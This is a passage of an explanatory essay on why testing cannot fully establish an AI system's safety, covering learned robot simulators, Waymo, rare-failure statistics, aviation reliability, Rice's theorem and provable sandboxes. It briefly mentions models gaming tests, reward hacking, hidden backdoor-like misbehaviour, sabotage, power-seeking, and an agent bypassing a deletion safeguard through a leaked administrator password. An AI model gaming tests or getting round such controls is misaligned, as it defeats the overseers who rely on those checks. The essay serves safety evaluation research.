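The researchers also tried using a similar amount of computation for much longer tests with many attempts. This produced more worrying behaviour, but the conversations were less realistic. For now, they recommend this approach to anyone who mainly wants to find bad behaviour, because current models seldom seem to game the tests. Anthropic, one of the companies whose models they tested, supplied most of the computing and employs one of the senior researchers. The study doesn't measure how often the behaviour occurs in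 real use, so it can't show whether the more realistic tests better predict behaviour after release.

### Robots in generated video

Robot engineers can check a simulated trial by repeating it with a physical robot. The program that controls a robot, called a policy, uses camera images to choose the next movement. In the newest simulators, only the first image is real. A learned world model takes each movement the policy chooses and generates the next images, which the policy uses to choose again.

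*ProWorld* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared three policies on four tasks in its own simulator and on real robots. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.95. On the same comparison, the correlations for two other simulators were 0.33 and 0.67, so a high correlation for one simulator is little evidence that another will predict real performance well.

The ProWorld simulator still overestimated how often bad policies succeed. A line fitted to its results predicts that a policy that always fails in reality would succeed about 10% of the time in simulation. Adding simulated failures to the training data had lowered that rate from about 18%. Learned simulators overestimate success because most recordings of robots show them succeeding. When a gripper misses a banana, the simulator may show the banana rising anyway. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, Tu,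 Wang and colleagues (2026) address the shortage of recorded failures without using any videos of failure. They alter the movements from successful recordings and reward their simulator for showing a plausible result.

Here too, simulated results can correlate highly with real ones and still contain large errors. *Inertial Video World Models* (November 2026) tests a policy at four stages of its training on opening and closing drawers. The simulated success rates were 14%, 56%, 58% and 69%, while the real rates, from separate trials, were 0%, 63%, 80% and 87%. The correlation is about 0.99, and the simulator ranks the four stages correctly, yet three of its four estimates are wrong by at least 13 percentage points. An engineer could use this simulator to choose the best of the four, but not to decide whether the best one is reliable enough to sell.

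Mixing easy and hard tasks can also raise a correlation, as mixing common and rare behaviours raised OpenAI's. *Physical Canvas* (2026) avoids this by calculating the correlation separately for each of four tasks. The average correlation rose from 0.60 to 0.89 after the developers added information about the state of the scene to the simulator's training.

A simulator can also predict how often policies succeed without predicting at what stage they fail. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven learned simulators reproduce how, where and when policies fail. Its main results use a conventional physics simulator as the reference, so they measure agreement between simulators. The learned simulator that best tracked success rates had a correlation of 0.60 with the reference for success, but only 0.05 for the stage of the task at which policies failed. Two runs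 of the reference simulator agreed closely on both measures (0.94 and 0.90), so chance explains little of the gap.

The learned simulators were especially poor at predicting where a policy stops working. In one test, a policy always picked up a bottle turned to one angle and always failed when the bottle was turned 20 degrees further. Four of the seven simulators predicted that the policy would do better at the second angle, one predicted no change, and the other two predicted a drop of only 20 percentage points. Across 60 pairs of nearby conditions, 95% of the predicted changes were too small. A developer relying on such a simulator would greatly overestimate how well the policy handles small changes in conditions.

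*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) describes a simulator built on Google's video model Veo. Researchers searched it for unsafe behaviour and then reproduced examples with real robots. Failures confirmed this way are useful for safety testing even if the simulator gets the failure rate wrong. The simulator also predicted success well when the researchers changed the background or added distracting objects. It was less helpful with unfamiliar objects, where every policy did badly and there was little difference between policies to predict.

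These checks only cover policies that engineers have already tried. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that reaches new situations or exploits a flaw in the simulation. ProWorld's developers adapted it using recordings from the same robot platform before they measured the correlation.

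### Cars, and the people around them

The robot arms in these experiments handle bottles and drawers, but a driverless car has to deal with people, who react to what they think it will do next. In *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, published in Understanding AI, the journalist Timothy B. Lee uses the driverless-car company Waymo to show what simulation can and can't do. By 2021 Waymo had reported 20 million miles on real roads and 20 billion in simulation. The simulated miles are about 25,000 times what a typical American drives in a lifetime.

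Lee writes that Waymo's cars crashed much less often than the average human driver but still had trouble with unusual traffic and with directions from police officers and firefighters. He thinks these situations are also the hardest to simulate. A simulation of an officer directing traffic has to include the officer's decisions as well as body, and no computer can simulate a human brain accurately. Waymo therefore has to simplify, and its simulated people sometimes behave differently from real ones.

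He argues against the idea that an AI could become superhuman by practising in a simulation. He isn't discussing safety tests, but they also need simulated people who act like real ones. His objection is weaker than it looks, because a simulator doesn't need to reproduce an officer's brain if it can predict the officer's signals well enough. Language models can now do this for what people type, though the tests above show that models can often tell the imitation from the real thing.

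Lee's second argument, which is harder to answer, is that simulation can't replace real data because engineers need real data to build a good simulation. He says Waymo's simulator is good because the company has recorded tens of millions of miles of real driving, which it can use to find and correct the simulator's mistakes. Similarly, he says engineers have to know how rockets fail to decide which details a rocket simulator can leave out, and they are likely to leave out the failures they don't yet know about.

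OpenAI's results fit this argument. Its best forecasts came from recent conversations with a similar model, and its forecasts from older public conversations were worse. Lee's most extreme example is a simulation of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. China could run any number of digital war games, but it can't hold practice invasions to check whether the games are accurate. Similarly, developers who simulate an AI's chance to seize power have no records of real attempts to learn from.

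## What would even an exact simulation leave unknown?

Suppose a simulated environment responds to every action exactly as the real world would, so the system behaves in the test just as it would after release. Developers can still watch only a finite number of runs, and a dangerous failure may be too rare to appear in any of them.

### How much a clean record proves

Say that every run has the same probability p of ending in a certain failure, and that the runs are independent, so the outcome of one doesn't affect the chances in another. The probability that n runs all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set this probability to 5%:

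(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

After n runs without a failure, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were higher, n runs would all pass less than one time in 20. So 300 runs without a failure support a claim of fewer than one failure in 100, and 3,000 support fewer than one in 1,000.

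Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. The chance that a million runs contain it is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1,000,000, or about 9.5%. If none did, the developer could only conclude that the rate is probably below three in a million, 30 times the true rate. Lowering that limit to one in 10 million would take about 30 million runs without a failure. If the product handled 100 million conversations a day, a failure at that rate would still happen about ten times a day.

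A system also has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. If its true failure rate were exactly one in 10 million, it would fail at least once in 30 million runs about 95% of the time. To have a 90% chance of no failures, it would need a true failure rate of about one in 285 million. If the developer plans to allow one failure, the test needs about 47 million runs to support the same claim.

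### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a common requirement that civil airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a one in ten chance of such a failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

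Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test for a similar requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. A system that just met it would run for an average of ten billion hours, or more than a million years, before failing. With 10,000 copies running side by side, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

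Testing can take too long even when developers fix the faults they find, as they usually do. Butler and Finelli modeled this improvement in a program whose failure rate had fallen from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as programmers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target. At ten inputs a second, finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

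Progress slows because testing tends to find the frequent faults first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so evidence from earlier tests without failures doesn't fully apply to the repaired program. The same difficulty arises whenever an AI developer retrains a model after a bad test result.

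Littlewood and Strigini also calculated what a clean record predicts. Suppose an observer knows nothing about a program except that it has run for a time t₀ without failing. Under their model of complete ignorance, the probability that it will run for a further time t without failing is

t₀/(t₀ + t).

Setting t equal to t₀ gives one half, so a program that has worked for 1,000 hours has an even chance of working for another 1,000. If we count conversations instead of hours, a model that has completed a million conversations without a failure has only about a 1% chance of completing the next 100 million without one. An observer with other reasons to trust the program would give better odds. But Littlewood and Strigini found that an observer who concludes from 1,000 hours of testing that a program will probably last a million hours must essentially have believed it beforehand.

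Cars present the same problem with a less demanding target. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers, who caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in the United States in 2013. The rule of three gives about 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are much more common, so a few million miles without one would support a similar claim about injury rates.

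*Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), a post on an engineering mailing list, quotes a message in which Lorenzo Strigini defends the argument. Strigini notes that the argument assumes the car and how people use it stay the same, and that it applies when miles without an accident are the only evidence of safety.

Statistical testing is more useful when the required reliability is modest or the system acts rarely. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system received only one input a month, and a tester could try an input every tenth of a second, about 16 days of testing would meet the aviation requirement. For an AI system that makes one serious decision a month, each test would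 take much longer than a tenth of a second, because it would have to recreate everything that led up to the decision.

### Looking where failures are likely

Testers can use far fewer runs if they know where failures are likely. In a method called importance sampling, they test risky situations more often than those situations occur in real use, then correct for the difference. Let D(x) be the probability of situation x in real use and Q(x) its probability in the test. Each failure counts as D(x)/Q(x) of a failure, and the estimated failure rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of runs.

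Suppose an agent makes a catastrophic mistake only when it has to repair a database whose backup is missing. Such repairs make up one task in 10,000, and the agent makes the mistake in one in 1,000 of them, so the overall rate is one in 10 million. A tester who runs 100,000 ordinary tasks will almost certainly see no mistakes. If all 100,000 tasks involve a missing backup, the tester can expect about 100. Weighting each mistake by 1/10,000, the normal frequency of these repairs, gives an estimated overall rate of one in 10 million, usually accurate to within 20%. Ordinary sampling would need a billion tasks to be as precise.

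The method fails if the agent also makes the mistake in tasks the tester didn't test. If it does so in one in a million of all other tasks, the true rate is 11 times the estimate, but the test doesn't show the difference. To rule out a failure rate that high in the other tasks, the tester would need about three million runs of them without the mistake. The weights can also be wrong, because nobody knows before release exactly how often customers will lose their backups.

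A computer can search for the risky inputs automatically. But *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that importance sampling will probably give an estimate of zero if it is hard to find even one input that triggers the behaviour.

Another approach is to extrapolate. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) starts with the probability that each test query would draw out a harmful response, and uses the highest of these to forecast what a much larger number of queries would produce. Engineers similarly estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. The forecast depends on the test queries resembling future ones, and on the most dangerous queries following the same trend as those in the sample.

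### More runs of the wrong test

A test in an inexact simulation has two kinds of error. Sampling error comes from having too few runs and shrinks as the tester adds more. Environment error comes from differences between the simulation and reality, so adding runs does not reduce it.

In the earlier example, a company's agent tidies a file server. If the agent makes a bad deletion in 1% of clean-ups on the imitation server but would do so in 2% on the real one, the company would typically find the results shown in the table.

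| Runs | Typical sampling error | Environment error | 95% interval for the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.5 points | 1 point | 0.4% to 2.5% |
| 40,000 | 0.05 points | 1 point | 0.90% to 1.10% |
| 4,000,000 | 0.005 points | 1 point | 0.99% to 1.01% |

The interval from the smallest test includes the true rate of 2%. The larger tests exclude it, so the extra runs have made the company more confident in the wrong answer. If p_S is the rate in the simulation and p_D the rate in deployment, the average squared error is

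p_S(1 − p_S)/n + (p_S − p_D)².

Only the first term contains n. More conversations would not have corrected OpenAI's forecast of calculator hacking, which was wrong by a factor of 21 mostly because of its simulated environment. Likewise, Waymo's 20 billion simulated miles exceed both of Kalra and Paddock's totals, but they would be enough only if they were as good as real ones.

Even an exact simulation of one customer's systems may not match another customer's systems. Littlewood and Strigini note that an operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that engineers had no method for converting a result from one environment to another.

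They find the same two kinds of error in arguments from a developer's track record. Suppose a developer's last ten models were all safe. If each model has the same unknown chance of being safe, and the observer starts with no idea what that chance is, the expected probability that the next model will be safe after n safe ones is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 11/12 in this case. That is about 92%, which is not very reassuring if the danger is a catastrophe. The figure also assumes that the new model is like the old ones, and a more capable model may not be.

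### Runs that share a cause

The rule of three applies to independent runs, and a tester may have far fewer of those than the total number of runs. Suppose 30 million runs consist of 3,000 scenarios repeated 10,000 times each. If a failure depends entirely on the scenario, the repeats add no information, and a test with no failures shows only that fewer than about one scenario in 1,000 causes the failure. If chance also plays a part within each scenario, the repeats add some information, but less than new scenarios would.

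Failures can also coincide after release. Butler and Finelli examined a safety method in which three teams write separate versions of a program and the system uses the majority answer. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. At one run a second, the chance of a system failure within an hour is about one in 100 million. If the failures are not independent, it could be as high as one in 100.

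Knight and Leveson tested the assumption with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than independent ones would have. As Littlewood and Strigini explain, some inputs are hard for everybody, so when one version fails on an input, the others are more likely to fail on it too. A developer who asks several AI models to check one another's work has the same problem, particularly if the models learned from similar data. And if thousands of copies of one model receive the same misleading document, they may all make the same mistake at about the same time.

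Short runs can't reveal a failure that takes a long time to develop, however many hours they add up to. For example, an agent that works for months after release and keeps notes for itself may write a wrong note that does no harm until the agent relies on it weeks later. Butler and Finelli describe a similar fault in ordinary software, where an error corrupts the program's internal state and spoils a later result. They write that if the chance of failure changes over time, a tester has to put the system into a typical state for each moment of interest and test it there. Testing an agent as it would be after six months therefore requires realistic records of six months' work.

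A test of one agent also can't show what happens when many agents interact. Among 1,000 agents there are 499,500 possible pairs, before counting larger groups or the order in which messages arrive. The Cassandra fault never appeared in small clusters, and it arose even though the machines only followed fixed rules.

### What computability theory proves

The obstacle so far has been the number or length of test runs. Some writers make the stronger claim that nobody can predict a sufficiently advanced AI, even in principle. They rely on Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in the early 1950s. The theorem covers any property of what programs do that some programs have and others lack, such as whether they ever print the word "yes". It states that no single procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program has that property.

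Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply this kind of reasoning to harm. Their proof goes as follows:

1. Suppose a program called Harm could examine any program and its input, and always determine correctly whether running it would harm people.
2. Take any program T that has no effect on the outside world. Write a second program that first runs T and then, if T finishes, does something harmful.
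3. The second program causes harm if T finishes, and causes none if T runs forever.
4. Harm could therefore be used to find out whether any program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case, so Harm can't exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues extend the result to a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than any human, by assuming that it could run any program and that its input could be as complex as the state of the world. They conclude that no algorithm can block all of the superintelligence's harmful actions while allowing all of its harmless ones. They add that approximate methods might still work with a small error rate.

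The theorem is correct, but it only rules out a procedure that works for every program. It doesn't show that any particular program is unpredictable. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies threats to humanity's survival, gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops. Anyone can see what it will do. Similarly, no procedure can settle every mathematical statement, but we can still prove particular ones, such as Pythagoras' theorem.

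CSER also argues that knowing what an AI could run doesn't establish what it will run. A person with a pencil and paper can carry out any computation, given enough time, but other people can often understand why they choose the ones they do. Engineers could in principle design an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that an AI restricted in this way could still help with problems like epidemics and poverty. The theorem doesn't settle this engineering disagreement. CSER accepts that complex AI systems may be very hard to predict in practice.

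Alfonseca and colleagues also claim that anyone who wants to know whether a program is harmful must simulate it. An exact simulation would eventually reveal any harm, but if the program ran forever without causing harm, the tester would never know when to stop waiting. A proof can sometimes answer the question without a simulation. For example, we know without running it that a program that starts at zero and keeps adding two will never reach an odd number.

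A time limit also changes the problem. To learn whether a program causes harm within a billion steps on a given input, the tester can run it for a billion steps. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar point about ordinary neural networks, which always finish after a fixed amount of computation. If the input has L bits, there are 2^L possible inputs, and a tester could in principle check them all against a rule that defines acceptable output. But an input of 1,000 bits, about two lines of text, has around 10³⁰¹ possibilities, too many for any realistic computer to check.

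An agent runs such a network in a loop, which might never end. Melo and colleagues suggest restoring the guarantee with a fixed limit on the number of steps. They also propose a filter that checks each output against a rule and replaces any that break it, which avoids having to test every input. The rule is difficult to write, because a filter that checks one output at a time could pass every step of a harmful plan, and nobody has a formal definition of harm that covers everything a developer would want to prevent.

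A programmer can also hide failures on purpose, using standard cryptographic methods to build a program whose rare misbehaviour no efficient tester would find by running it.

### Evidence from inside the system

A developer who can examine a system's internal workings can estimate how likely a failure is without waiting for one to happen. Just before a language model chooses its next token, it computes a long list of numbers called activations. It uses them to score each possible token and, in the simplest setting, produces the one with the highest score. A rare token therefore corresponds to a small region of possible activations, and a researcher can estimate how likely the activations are to fall in that region even if they never have.

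*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* introduced one such method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition. It rescales the activations so that their components are uncorrelated, then splits each sample into a part that points towards the rare token and the remainder. It then combines the first part of one sample with the remainder of another. With 10,000 samples, this gives 100 million combinations, some of which may fall in the region even if no original sample did.

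The combinations are realistic only if the two parts vary independently, and parts can be uncorrelated without being independent. For instance, if a number is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, it is uncorrelated with its square, even though it determines its square. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), which studies tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, warns that the method can give biased estimates for this reason. Butler and Finelli made a similar objection to voting programs, where a very small probability also came from assuming independence.

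The method also needs a specified distribution of inputs, so developers must still predict what users will ask. And it estimates the probability of a single token, whereas a developer worried about sabotage needs the probability of a long series of actions, each of which may look harmless.

Developers can also design part of a system so that they can prove how it will behave. In the file-server example, the company could take away the agent's permission to delete files and instead give it a small program that moves them to a holding folder for 30 days. Engineers might be able to prove that this program never erases a file early, whatever requests the agent sends. The proof would cover requests that no tester had thought of and would still hold if the company replaced the agent with a more capable one.

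Littlewood and Strigini warn that a proof can contain mistakes, and that it applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. The proof about the holding folder assumes that the agent can reach the files only through that program. If somebody has left an administrator's password in one of the files, the agent may be able to bypass the program and delete anything.
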